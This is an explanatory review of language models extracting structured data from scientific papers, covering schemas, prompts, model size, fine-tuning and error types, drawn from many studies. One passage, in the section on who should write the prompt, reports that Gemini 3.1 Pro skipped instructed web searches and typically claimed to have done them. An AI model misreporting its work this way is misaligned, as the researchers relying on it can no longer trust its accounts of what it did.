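The main AI companies offer a *structured output* mode that is meant to prevent formatting errors. The user submits the schema separately, and at each step the software blocks any token that would break the format. Ferguson and colleagues repeated their whole test in this mode. The share of usable files fell from 51% to 37%, mostly because the services rejected some schemas, including the one for résumés, which all of them rejected.

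On research papers, the effect of structured-output mode varied by company. The share of correct fields rose from 6% to 51% for GPT-5.2 and from 0% to 32% for GPT-5. Both Gemini models also improved, but both Claude models fell to zero. A team can check in a few minutes whether a service accepts its schema, and if it does, the mode is worth trying.

A correctly formatted file can still contain wrong data. For the sports results, 90% of the files were usable but only 12.5% of the fields passed, though the scoring was strict about how models arranged the athletes' records.

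Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, studied the link between formatting and wrong values in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to extract five to about ten fields from each of 995 short e-mails, such as requests for sick leave or equipment loans. The researchers compared five ways of requesting the output, which differed in whether the software enforced a format and whether the prompt contained the schema and an example.

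How the output was requested mattered more than the size of the model. A good choice made the smaller and less reliable models produce valid files, but it also increased the number of wrong values. A model that would otherwise have returned an unusable answer may now return a valid file with wrong values, which is worse for a database because a broken file is easier to detect.

The ranking of the five methods also reflects the needs of an office more than a laboratory. Tenckhoff and colleagues deducted two points for a missing value and only one for a wrong value, so a model lost fewer points for a wrong guess than for a blank field. In addition, GPT-4o had written the e-mails to contain every required item. Scientific papers often omit items, so the schema must let the model return an explicit null.

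### Who should write the prompt

Writing a detailed prompt takes an expert's time, so Romanov and colleagues tested whether models could write one themselves. They gave each of seven models a short description of the data they wanted from the calcium-binding papers. They told each model to search the web for prompting advice and the field's terminology, write three prompts and merge them into one. The model then ran the merged prompt five times on each of eight papers.

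GPT-5.5 got 95.6% of the expected values right with the expert's prompt and 90.3% with its own. The eight papers contain 26 sets of experimental conditions with seven fields each, so the difference is about ten values out of 182. Claude Opus scored 85.5% with its own prompt, a drop of 4.8 points. The other five models scored between 57.8% and 74.5%. The study lists the Claude Opus version as both 4.7 and 4.8.

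Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, 32.5 points. It skipped the web searches despite repeated instructions, and Romanov and colleagues report that it typically claimed to have done them. Because it skipped this step, the loss is weak evidence of how well Gemini can write a prompt when it has the right information.

The expert's prompt helped most with the measuring method, where average accuracy fell by 27.5 points without it. Accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points for temperature, species, magnesium concentration and the two affinity constants. The losses for the constants came mainly from the weaker models, since GPT-5.5's accuracy on them fell by only 1.1 points. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the form of the troponin, which was the hardest item for the models even with the expert's prompt, so the expert's instructions had evidently not solved that problem.

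Romanov and colleagues also scored each prompt on how many of the expert's 38 components it contained. These included the definition of the task, which part of a paper to trust when two parts conflict, how to calculate missing values, special cases and worked examples. Merging three prompts into one raised this score for every model. But a higher score did not reliably lead to more accurate extraction. DeepSeek V4 wrote the second most complete prompt and came fifth in accuracy. With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

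A practical compromise is to have a strong model draft the prompt and an expert correct it, especially the rules for experimental methods. The expert can also add obsolete terms. Some of the calcium papers from the 1980s used names that have since changed, and Opus 4.7, which follows instructions very literally, had trouble when the prompt did not mention them.

A few worked examples are usually enough. Jahin and colleagues found that the benefit of examples levelled off at about three on the drug-discovery papers. The prompt must also match the schema. Their drug-discovery module has five types of measurement, but the prompt lists only four, so the model has no correct label for the fifth. Generating the prompt's list of terms directly from the schema would prevent such mismatches.

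### A schema and prompt for one bandgap record

The sentence "SrFBiS2 is a semiconductor with a direct bandgap of 0.8 eV" could fit a schema with only a material, a value and a unit. The value in the samarium nitride paper needs more fields because it is approximate and applies to one magnetic phase. The schema below can record both details. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured how accurately a model would fill it in.

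| Field | Permitted content | SrFBiS2 | Samarium nitride |
|---|---|---|---|
| material | Name or formula as printed | SrFBiS2 | SmN |
| state | Phase, doping or other condition that distinguishes this material, or null | null | antiferromagnetic phase |
| value | Number | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| relation | equal, approximate, less_than or greater_than | equal | approximate |
| spread | Uncertainty or range as printed, or null | null | null |
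| unit | eV or meV | eV | eV |
| gap_type | direct, indirect or null | direct | null |
| method | How the researchers obtained the value, or null | null | optical absorption |
| quote | Sentence or table row that contains the value | (the sentence above) | (the sentence with "about 0.7 eV") |

The schema includes "relation" and "spread" fields because only 144 of the 220 bandgaps that Ning and colleagues recorded were plain fixed values. Another 47 had a range or an uncertainty. Material, state and method together identify a record, so an optical measurement and a calculation for the same compound stay separate.

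The prompt could read as follows, with the full text of one paper after it.

```
Extract every bandgap reported in the paper below. Return a JSON list
with one record for each combination of material, state and method.
Each record has these fields: material, state, value, relation, spread,
unit, gap_type, method, quote.
```

Rules
1. Extract bandgaps only. Leave out all other energies.
2. If a sentence refers to the material as "it" or "the film", find the
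   full name elsewhere in the paper.
3. Look for the phase, doping and method in earlier sentences, captions
   and table headers as well.
4. relation must be equal, approximate, less_than or greater_than.
   Use approximate for "about", "roughly" or "~".
5. Record "zero bandgap" as value 0, relation equal, unit eV.
6. Copy numbers and units as printed. Do not convert or calculate.
7. gap_type must be direct, indirect or null.
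8. Use null if the paper does not give the information. Do not guess.
9. In quote, copy the sentence or table row that contains the value.
10. If the paper reports no bandgap, return an empty list.

Example
Text: "Annealed films of compound A have an indirect gap of ~2.1 eV."
Record: {"material": "compound A", "state": "annealed film",
"value": 2.1, "relation": "approximate", "spread": null, "unit": "eV",
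"gap_type": "indirect", "method": null, "quote": "Annealed films of
compound A have an indirect gap of ~2.1 eV."}
```

The example uses an invented compound so that the model cannot copy a real answer from it. Rule 6 leaves unit conversion to software, which multiplies and divides more reliably than a language model. Under the same rule, if a paper says only that the gap "decreases from 2.07 eV by 0.15 eV", the model should record 2.07, and a person or program can calculate the second value from the quotation.

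Ning and colleagues warn that extracting the source sentence at the same time as the data may reduce accuracy. Their models, which were older and mostly small, had trouble finding and formatting data in one step. With a model of that kind, a second prompt could collect the source sentences after the first has collected the values.

For SrFBiS2, a correct answer looks like this:

```
[{"material": "SrFBiS2", "state": null, "value": 0.8,
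  "relation": "equal", "spread": null, "unit": "eV",
  "gap_type": "direct", "method": null,
  "quote": "SrFBiS2 is a semiconductor with a direct bandgap of 0.8 eV"}]
```

The method is null here only because it is not in the sentence. The model should be able to fill it in from the whole paper.

Samarium nitride is the better test of the prompt because the model has to find the phase in an earlier sentence and keep the word "about". If the model returns null for the state, rule 3 needs to be more specific. The trial should also include several papers that report no bandgap, where the correct answer is an empty list.

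## Why small open models often do worse

A team needs an open-weight model to run a prompt like the one for bandgaps on its own computers. Most laboratories only have the hardware for a small one, with up to about 30 billion parameters. These models usually find fewer of the records in a paper than large commercial models do.

### Openness and size

The largest open-weight models come fairly close to the best closed ones. In the calcium study by Romanov and colleagues, the four Chinese models, including the open-weight GLM-5.1, trailed the three leading closed models by 4 to 9 points on average. The much smaller Qwen3.6 27B missed nearly half of the mineral records in the study by Shakya and colleagues.

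Models from different companies differ in age and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark that uses images of documents, compares models of different sizes from the same family. Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images, scored 38.5 points with 3 billion parameters and 61.4 with 72 billion. The best closed model still scored over 18 points more than the best open one.

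Size matters less on some tasks. In the study by Tan and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B, which is near the upper size limit for a small model, beat GPT-5.4 at linking fields about variables and effects but did worse at linking study descriptors, such as the population and the sample size.

A model's age matters too. Jahin and colleagues ran ArticleMiner with three small open-weight models from 2024 or earlier (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). On the glass-composition PDFs, Qwen2.5 had an F1 of 57.8%, more than 20 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 4 points below GPT-4o, a closed model from the same year as Qwen2.5. On the machine-learning papers, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 scored 50.2% and 51.1%, both above GPT-4o's 45.6%.

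On the nine drug-discovery papers, Qwen2.5 had the lowest F1 of all eight models when ArticleMiner started from PDFs (12.5%) and the highest when it started from ready-made tables (64.1%). The exact ranking may be chance with so few papers, but such a large difference suggests that badly parsed text caused many more of this model's errors than the chemistry did.

### Low recall

Small models now tend to miss data more than they output false data. The table shows ArticleMiner's results on the glass papers.

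| Model | Precision, PDFs | Recall, PDFs | Precision, ready-made tables | Recall, ready-made tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 66.4% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 47.9% | 92.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.3% | 43.0% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 38.2% | 60.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 73.8% |

On PDFs, the three small models had 79 to 88% precision but only 10 to 43% recall. Jahin and colleagues point out that ArticleMiner's validity checks can reject a wrong record but cannot restore one the model never produced.

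Much of the high precision comes from the software around the models. With only a few-shot prompt, the same three models reached 12% to 34% precision on the same PDFs. The validity checks may not explain all of the difference, because ArticleMiner also differs in how it reads the PDFs and retries failed extractions.

The PDFs also cause much of the low recall. When Llama 3.1 was given ready-made tables instead, its recall rose from 10.3% to 73.8%, which is higher than its precision. On these tables, the small models still had lower precision and recall than the closed ones.

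Other studies found the same pattern of low recall. When Tan and colleagues had models process papers one at a time, linking variables to units, methods and effect sizes, Qwen 3.5-9B had slightly higher precision than GPT-5.4 (57.1% against 54.9%) but much lower recall (39.6% against 54.7%). *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026) reviews a test of four open models with up to 12 billion parameters on German pathology and radiology reports. The models were fairly precise but found so few of the medical terms that F1 was only 18 to 23%.

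Older small models also produced many false records. In the bandgap study by Ning and colleagues, only 7% of the records that ChatExtract extracted with Llama 2 13B were correct, so anyone using the output would first have had to remove hundreds of false ones.

Large models also miss data. *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature* (Keck, Broadbent and Altermatt, 2026) used GPT-4o to find which species eat, infect or compete with which others in 83,910 articles. In a random sample of 500 paragraphs, precision was 89.5% and recall was 70.0%. Low recall is therefore a general weakness that tends to be worse in small models.

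### An audit with a 4-billion-parameter model

Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, used a small model to check whether physics papers include enough detail for others to repeat their simulations. The papers are about extremely thin materials whose atoms form pentagons. Their simulations use density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's properties from quantum mechanics. To repeat one, a researcher needs details such as the software used, the fineness of the calculation grid and when the program stops refining its answer.

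The model, Qwen3 4B, ran on a laptop. For each of 20 settings, it had to indicate whether the paper reported the setting, extract the value and quote the supporting sentence. A program then searched the paper for the quotation and changed the answer to "not reported" if it found neither the whole quotation nor six consecutive words from it.

A second check deleted any number that did not appear in the paper. This removed 51 values, about 16% of those it could test. Some were well-known constants that the model had presumably memorised in training. For example, the model gave 3.64 Å, the ideal spacing of the repeating pattern in penta-graphene, for unrelated compounds.

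To measure accuracy, an expert read 25 of the papers and recorded which of nine essential settings each one reported. Some settings did not apply to every paper, so this gave 201 judgements. Sharma compared these judgements with the model's answers on the laptop and on a larger graphics processor, the Tesla T4. The cache in the table is the model's working memory of the text it has processed so far.

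| Hardware | Precision | Recall | "Not reported" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 4 GiB of graphics memory, compressed cache | 95.7% | 67.3% | 36.5% |
| Tesla T4, 15 GiB, compressed cache | 96.3% | 78.8% | 47.0% |
| Tesla T4, 15 GiB, uncompressed cache | 99.2% | 73.9% | 44.9% |

On the laptop, the model marked 116 settings as reported and was wrong about only five. It marked the other 85 as not reported, but 54 of those were in the papers. Each of these misses became a false claim that a setting was missing from the paper, whereas a missed value in an ordinary database only leaves a gap.

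The precision slightly overstates the model's performance, because it measures only whether a paper reports a setting. The model correctly named eight of ten software packages that the expert had also identified by name. The recall may slightly understate the model's performance, because converting the PDFs to text removed six of the settings that the expert had found in them. Only one expert labelled the papers, so agreement between experts was not measured.

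The audit counted only 19 of 57 papers (33%) as reporting everything needed to set up the calculation again. It also recorded 21% as not naming their software. But every paper the expert labelled did name it, and the model had missed it in about one in seven of those. Sharma rightly treats the rates for individual settings as upper limits on how often physicists leave them out.

The 33% figure may be closer to the truth. On the 25 labelled papers, the model and the expert disagreed about whether five were complete. The errors nearly cancelled out, leaving a net difference of one paper, but with so few papers this could be luck.

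### Measured causes and guesses

**Limited memory** is the best-measured cause. The laptop's graphics processor could not always hold all 37 layers of the model, so the main processor handled up to 14 of them, and the number changed each time the model loaded. Recall rose from 67.3% on the laptop to 78.8% on the Tesla T4, which held the whole model with the same compression.

On the laptop, the model sometimes returned nothing for a paper. Sharma ran it three times on each of 69 papers and kept every setting that passed the checks in at least one run. For 21 papers, at least one run returned nothing, and for 17 of those, all three did. According to Sharma, splitting the model between processors slightly changes the arithmetic, which can turn a single "true" into "false" and cause the model to return an empty record.

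Limited memory also restricts how much text the model can process. For nine papers, the software running the model discarded the beginning of the prompt without warning, and Sharma's program had to retry with a larger context window. Sending only excerpts would save memory but lose data. In a test on sentences known to contain the settings, a keyword search found only 58% of the needed text, and 71% when it selected twice as much text.

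**Compression.** To save memory, people often store a model's parameters and cache with fewer bits per number. On the Tesla T4, recall was lower without cache compression (73.9% against 78.8%), so compressing the cache does not seem to explain the missed settings. Precision was higher without it, so the model was probably more selective in what it extracted. The effect of compressing the parameters is unknown, because all three accuracy tests used parameters compressed to about four bits.

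Small open models do worse partly because of interference in long inputs. When Tan and colleagues gave models one paper at a time instead of about ten, Qwen 3.5-9B's F1 for linked fields about variables rose by 22 points. Interference does not explain the whole gap with GPT-5.4, because Qwen's recall was still 15 points lower with only one paper in the prompt.

**Output limits.** In the geochemistry test, Jahin and colleagues capped each answer from the three small models at 512 tokens. Without a cap, the models sometimes generated text indefinitely, such as by listing one isotope after another. With the cap, all three returned broken output when choosing among 189 types of mineral deposit. The cap did not apply to the glass papers, so it cannot explain the low recall there.

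The small models scored 52.6 to 54.0 in total on geochemistry, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.0. About two thirds of the gap between Sonnet and Qwen2.5 came from information about the paper, such as the deposit type, where Qwen2.5 scored 22.2 and Sonnet 71.6. The cap probably caused some of this gap, but it is unclear how much, because nobody ran the small models successfully without it and they were tested on 26 papers instead of 28.

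**Stopping early.** A model may extract the first part of a long list and then stop. Researchers have measured this in large commercial models, but none of these studies measured whether it contributes to the gap between large and small models. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) tested extraction from business documents with a benchmark called *ExtractBench*, which is unrelated to Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The commercial models often cut long lists short, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50. The team's company sells the product that ranked first, but that is no reason to doubt the drop in Gemini's score.

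*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) also found that recall fell with length, in this case for letters from the public to officials. One of its four possible explanations is that models tend to select only a few quotations. Another is that some experts marked very long passages, which would lower the measured recall even if the model had found the main points.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much a model leaves out. In *Padding to k* (2026), eight open-weight models listed items from texts such as reviews and job advertisements. They left out 17.0% of the true items when the prompt gave no number, and 24.3% when it said that fewer items were fine. When the software enforced a minimum, they left out 8.6%. But if a text had fewer true items than the minimum, about 90% of the lists contained extra entries. Forcing a model to return more records is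 therefore a poor way to reduce omissions in a scientific database.

Indirect but fairly strong evidence suggests that small open models follow instructions poorly. With the few-shot prompt and ready-made tables of glass data, Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 94.7% and Qwen2.5 only 13.6%, while Mistral produced no correct records. With ArticleMiner, recall on the same tables rose to 78.5% for Qwen2.5 and 54.1% for Mistral. The small models could evidently read many of the tables, but they needed much more help to turn them into complete lists of records. Jahin and colleagues do not examine the failed answers, so it is unclear whether the models used the wrong format, stopped early or misunderstood the task.

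**Unfamiliar terminology.** Small open models may do worse because they are less familiar with specialised terms, but this is mostly conjecture, and some of the evidence is against it. Qwen2.5 had the best score of all eight models on the ready-made drug-discovery tables, despite their specialised vocabulary. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) found that a model recovered 61% of the passages with the most proper nouns and 43% of those with the fewest. Names of drugs or body parts may make a passage easier to recognise. The model recovered 37% of passages with cautious wording and 40% of those with negation, compared with 48 to 49% of passages without them.

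Small models can vary less between runs than larger ones. In Tan and colleagues' study, the standard deviation across three runs averaged about one point or less for Qwen 3.5-9B and about six points for the much larger MiniMax-M2.5. Large closed models vary too. When Keck and colleagues ran GPT-4o 100 times on each of 100 paragraphs, two runs agreed on average 82% of the time about whether an interaction was present. Variation makes a single test less reliable, but it does not explain why small models score lower on average.

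### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on examples of the task is the most promising way to improve a small model. Dagdelen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this worked for materials science. They trained GPT-3 and Llama 2 on passages paired with the correct records, to teach them, for instance, to link a dopant (a substance added in small amounts) to the material that contains it.

Training every parameter of even a small model takes expensive hardware. Elvas and Carvalho report that Llama 3.1 8B requires more than 140 GB of graphics memory. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. QLoRA also compresses the original parameters, which reduces the memory needed to about 13 GB. One team used QLoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B in a day on a single consumer graphics card.

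That model was trained to find the names of diseases, chemicals and genes in biomedical text. Its F1 averaged 89.7% on the three datasets used to train it and 73.5% on other datasets. The drop suggests that a model tuned on one collection of papers may not do as well on another.

Fine-tuning can improve recall in particular. In another study that Elvas and Carvalho describe, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA raised its recall by 31% when the prompt had no examples and by 14% when the prompt included them. Adding examples without fine-tuning raised recall by 23%. Adding examples is much quicker than fine-tuning, so it makes sense to try it first.

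For some tasks, an even smaller model is enough. On the German pathology reports, a fine-tuned BERT model with 111 million parameters had an F1 of 87.4%. The four general models with up to 12 billion parameters scored at most about 23% across the two kinds of report, although the scoring was not identical. Older taggers are still a good choice for projects that only need to mark names in text.

Most of these results are for finding names in medical text, which is easier than building a record with six linked fields. They do not show how well a current small model, once fine-tuned, would extract complete records from whole papers. Recent research also uses old models. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), for example, applies LoRA to open models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, for use on academic articles.

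Keck and colleagues recommend small fine-tuned models as a direction for ecology, but they did not fine-tune one. They used GPT-4o with a detailed prompt and one example, and achieved a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 70.0%. Those figures would be a useful target for a local model on the same paragraphs.

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on scientific text in general. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, they compared seven models tuned for science with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote paragraphs about 2,500 scientific concepts and then listed references. Software checked the claims against survey articles and, for some models, web pages. It also looked up the references in a publication database.

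The scientific models were somewhat less factual overall, with a median score of 0.632 on the check against survey articles, compared with 0.667 for the general models. All seven scientific models gave fewer valid references than their general counterparts. The results for claims were more mixed, and one scientific model, OpenScholar, did better than its base model on the web check. The checking software was unreliable, and its agreement with human judges (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.05 for one method and 0.27 for the other.

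This result is a reason not to choose a model just because its developers trained it on scientific publications. Comparing it first with the general version on a few of the team's own papers would be a better basis for the choice. The result doesn't count against fine-tuning on correct records from the right kind of paper, because the test required the models to write from memory, whereas an extraction model is given the paper.

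### Reasons to use a local model anyway

Researchers may have to use a local model because of licences. A university may have the right to analyse a publisher's articles on its own computers but not to upload them to another company's server. Keck and colleagues avoided this problem by using only open-access articles, which excluded the rest of the literature.

Privacy can determine the choice of model for patient records, unpublished results or commercial research, though it matters less for published papers. Elvas and Carvalho favour local models for hospitals because the records never have to leave the building. Some computational chemists work on networks with no outside connection, where a commercial service would not work.

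A local model is also easier to keep unchanged. A laboratory can store a copy of an open-weight model and use it again years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time. The same stored file can still produce different output, however. Sharma's model gave varying results on the laptop but identical ones in three runs on the Tesla T4, so a team should also record the hardware, software version and compression.

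Cost may be a weak argument for using open models. Sharma considers commercial fees prohibitive for a project that needs many rounds of testing, and processed about 4.7 million tokens of input before the final run. Keck and colleagues paid about $582 to process 414 million tokens with GPT-4o at a discounted batch rate. At that rate, Sharma's test runs would have cost about $7.

At the 10 to 32 cents per paper in the mineral study, sending 100,000 whole papers to the newest models would cost between $10,000 and $32,000. A team that runs a local model avoids these fees but still has to pay for hardware, electricity and the expert time needed to label examples and look for missed records.

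## Whether hallucination, omission or mislabelling dominates

In most published error counts, missing data and misread real data outnumber invented data. The proportions depend heavily on the model, the software around it, and what each research team calls a hallucination.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a paper prints the DNA sequence ACGTTGCA and a model returns ACGTTGGA. The returned sequence is not in the paper and does not follow from it, so strictly speaking it is a hallucination. But the model miscopied one letter, and anyone who checks the paper can find the right sequence. It makes sense to count such near copies separately from sequences that resemble nothing in the paper.

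Attaching a value to the wrong material is a mislabelling if both the value and the material's name appear in the paper.

Values quoted from earlier papers are harder to classify. Physicists often mention a known bandgap, such as 3.4 eV for zinc oxide, before they report their own result. A record of the old value is correct if the schema covers every bandgap in the text, but it is over-extraction if the schema covers only new measurements. If the record also pairs the old value with the new paper's measurement method, it is mislabelled.

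Over-extraction means extracting real, correctly labelled data that nobody requested, such as a melting point in a project on bandgaps. Recording some other energy as a bandgap is mislabelling.

Research teams classify these errors differently. In the GPT-3.5 test of ARETE, Branco and colleagues called the five false records that did not come from misread characters "hallucinations", but apparently none was invented. Most involved species that the source paper mentioned only in passing, for example in its references. The rest attached real places to the wrong species. Under a stricter definition of hallucination, these errors would count as over-extraction and mislabelling instead.

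Jahin and colleagues count any extracted value with no counterpart in the reference data as over-extraction, whether it is real or invented. They categorise errors by comparing the values, then checking the type and unit, so their error counts may not include correct values attached to the wrong compound. The table shows how three teams would probably label the same errors.

| Error | Ning and colleagues | Jahin and colleagues | Branco and colleagues |
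|---|---|---|---|
| Item that is nowhere in the paper | Hallucination | Over-extraction, or a near miss if it is within 5% of a reference value | Hallucination |
| Real value, wrong material or species | Wrong material, wrong value or swapped pair | Possibly not counted | Hallucination |
| Real data that nobody requested | Wrong value, if recorded as a bandgap | Over-extraction | Hallucination |

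The number of errors people find also depends on how they look for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. Without guidance, only one to three of them noticed any particular kind of hallucination. One spotted false citation details, partly because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. At least five found such errors when they used a checklist of possible errors. The study tested answers to questions rather than database records, but the result suggests that reading without a checklist can underestimate how much a model invents.

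Few studies publish the counts needed for a fair comparison. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications on clinical research, 99 of which did not give the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. The reviewers also found that reporting of recall had worsened since large language models arrived, which makes omissions especially hard to see.

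### What was wrong with the false bandgap records

Ning and colleagues classified the false records from all twelve tool variants in their bandgap study. They gave each record up to two labels, so the counts in the table add up to 1,582 for 1,126 false records.

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The number is in the paper but is not a bandgap | 461 |
| Wrong material | The material is in the paper, but the paper gives no bandgap for it | 394 |
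| Incomplete material | A necessary detail, such as the phase, is missing | 294 |
| Hallucination | The material or the value is not in the paper | 265 |
| Inaccurate value | For example, "1.45 eV" for "~1.45 eV" | 114 |
| Wrong unit | For example, 100 eV for 100 meV | 40 |
| Swapped pair | Two or more materials have each other's values | 14 |

By this count, at most 265 of the 1,126 false records contained something invented. At least 861 (76%) consisted of real content that the tool had misread, mislabelled or copied incompletely. The true share of inventions could be somewhat higher, because a made-up number may happen to match one elsewhere in the paper.

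The label for swapped pairs covers only materials that have exchanged values, so its low count does not show that the tools linked values to materials well. If a tool attached a bandgap to a material for which the paper reports none, the record counted as "wrong material" instead.

Most of the false records in the table came from one obsolete model, Llama 2 13B. The three variants that used it produced 712 of the 1,126, and Ning and colleagues report that it consistently hallucinated and failed to identify the material or the value. For 112 of the 163 papers that had no bandgap, at least one of the twelve variants extracted one anyway, and Llama 2 13B probably explains much of that result too.

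The other tools repeatedly gave incomplete material names. This was the main failure of Kimi, which produced the most false records in this group (112). Such an error is partly an omission. If "SmN" is missing its magnetic phase, the entry is wrong in a schema with one field for the material, but in a schema with a separate field for the phase, the name is correct and the phase is blank.

These labels cannot show how many records the tools missed entirely, because they apply only to records that a tool produced. The totals do give a minimum, however. Without Llama 2, nine variants remain. Each had 220 records to find, or 1,980 in all. Together they extracted 264 correctly, missed 1,716 and produced 414 false records. Some of the false records were failed attempts at a real one, which also counts as missed. Even if all 414 were failed attempts, each at a different record, the number of complete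 omissions would be

1,716 − 414 = 1,302

These nine variants missed at least three real records for every false one they produced. Llama 2 may produce more false records than it misses real ones. In ChatExtract, it produced 395 false records and missed 191 real ones.

### How ArticleMiner changed the mix

Jahin and colleagues compared the errors of their full pipeline, ArticleMiner, with those of a simple few-shot prompt. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started from PDFs. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares and the totals.

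| Papers and method | Over-extraction | Omission | Wrong type or unit | Near miss | All errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, few-shot | 10.5% | 70.9% | 18.0% | 0.7% | 440 | 312 |
| Drug discovery, ArticleMiner | 57.0% | 16.1% | 26.6% | 0.4% | 704 | 113 |
| Machine learning, few-shot | 27.6% | 49.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 1,679 | 836 |
| Machine learning, ArticleMiner | 59.9% | 30.7% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 2,163 | 664 |
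| Glass, few-shot | 12.1% | 75.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 2,697 | 2,036 |
| Glass, ArticleMiner | 2.7% | 92.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 1,721 | 1,585 |

With the few-shot prompt, omission was the most common error on all three subjects, making up 50% to 76% of errors. With ArticleMiner, over-extraction became the most common error on the drug-discovery and machine-learning papers, but omission was still the most common on the glass papers.

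An error type's share can mislead. In the glass results, omissions rose from 75.5% to 92.1% of the errors even though their number fell from about 2,036 to 1,585, only because the other errors fell much faster. ArticleMiner left out fewer values than the few-shot prompt on every subject.

A higher total error count can also be misleading. On the drug-discovery papers, ArticleMiner made 704 errors, while the few-shot prompt made 440, partly because it extracted so little. ArticleMiner's F1 was still twice as high (32.1% against 15.8%).

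ArticleMiner's low recall on these papers apparently came mostly from mislabelling records it had found, rather than from omitting them. Its recall was 34.0%, so about 305 of the 462 reference records had no exact match in its output. It gave 187 values the wrong type or unit and missed 113 altogether, a total of 300 that accounts for almost the whole shortfall. A better prompt should therefore help more than a better parser.

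Jahin and colleagues do not report how much of the over-extracted data was real, but the precision scores suggest that much of it was. On drug discovery, ArticleMiner's precision rose from 30.4% with PDFs to 57.8% with ready-made tables, which presumably left out the tables the annotators had not wanted. The pipeline also contributed to the over-extraction, since removing its preliminary skim of each paper more than doubled precision on the same PDFs.

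The most common type of error also depended on the model. When GPT-4o ran in the same pipeline, omissions made up most of the errors in all three subjects: 62.7% in drug discovery, 59.3% in machine learning and 82.7% in glass. ArticleMiner therefore does not make every model extract too much.

### Near copies of DNA sequences

Most of the results so far concern short names and numbers, but models can make different kinds of errors when they have to copy long strings letter by letter. *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM* (2025) compares nine models on extracting the sequences of DNA probes, which are short strands designed to bind to a matching stretch of DNA. The test used ten real articles and an artificial one containing 100 probes.

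One study scored how far each hallucinated sequence was from the true one, with 0 for an exact copy. For all the models, most hallucinations had a distance of 0.5 or less. The models had changed or dropped letters, or misread the shorthand for repeated blocks. Sequences further from anything in the text were rarer. The 0.5 limit is loose, since it might allow half of the letters to differ, but the pattern still suggests bad copying more than invention.

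Another result in the same paper seems to contradict this one. When the team ran its finished software with a Qwen model, only 208 of about 1,500 extracted sequences passed the automatic checks. The researchers concluded that models tend to return either correct sequences or complete nonsense, rather than near copies.

The two results may be compatible. The researchers also report that a search could often match the nonsense sequences to real ones, so many were probably badly garbled copies. The checks accepted a sequence if 90% of it matched the text, so a 20-letter probe with one wrong letter could have passed as correct.

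The DeepSeek models omitted fewer probes than GPT-4o but returned more false sequences. Repeatedly prompting a model for more sequences did not measurably raise the hallucination rate, although the test was small. In *Padding to k*, by contrast, models filled their lists with extra entries to meet a required minimum. The results may differ because the DNA team let the models return an empty answer when they had nothing left to extract.

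### Omissions in free-text answers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) covers a less rigid kind of extraction, in which four commercial models answered questions about 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer. The researchers compared the content of 75 free-text answers from each model with the combined answers of three experts. The table shows how many answers had each kind of difference.

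| Model | Left out a point the experts made | Invented or distorted something | Added a correct point the experts had left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |

The two frontier models invented nothing in these answers, but about nine in ten of their answers left something out. The omission rate was this high partly because an answer counted as having an omission if it lacked a point that any of the three experts had made. The experts often mentioned different points, so a typical expert would also have omitted a lot by this measure. The researchers considered most of the omissions minor, except in answers about a study's methods, where the models often failed to comment on the sample size or on possible errors in the paper.

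The smaller models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, omitted points from slightly fewer answers than the larger ones did. This is weak evidence against the idea that small models always omit more, because the difference is at most four answers out of 75, and the two smaller models are commercial ones whose size is not public. The answers were also free text, so the models did not have to complete a fixed list of records, which is where small open-weight models did worst in extraction.

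The smaller models made more false statements. GPT-5 Nano's seven faulty answers contained four different errors, some repeated. For example, it misread a table of counts, and it wrongly claimed that a study had no proper controls, which could lead a reviewer to dismiss a sound paper.

Elsewhere in the same study, the frontier models did invent some contradictions when asked to find them within a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one false contradiction and GPT-5 reported two. Gemini's answer said that the figures for a subgroup did not add up, although its own arithmetic showed that they did. Asking for contradictions may make a model more likely to report false ones.

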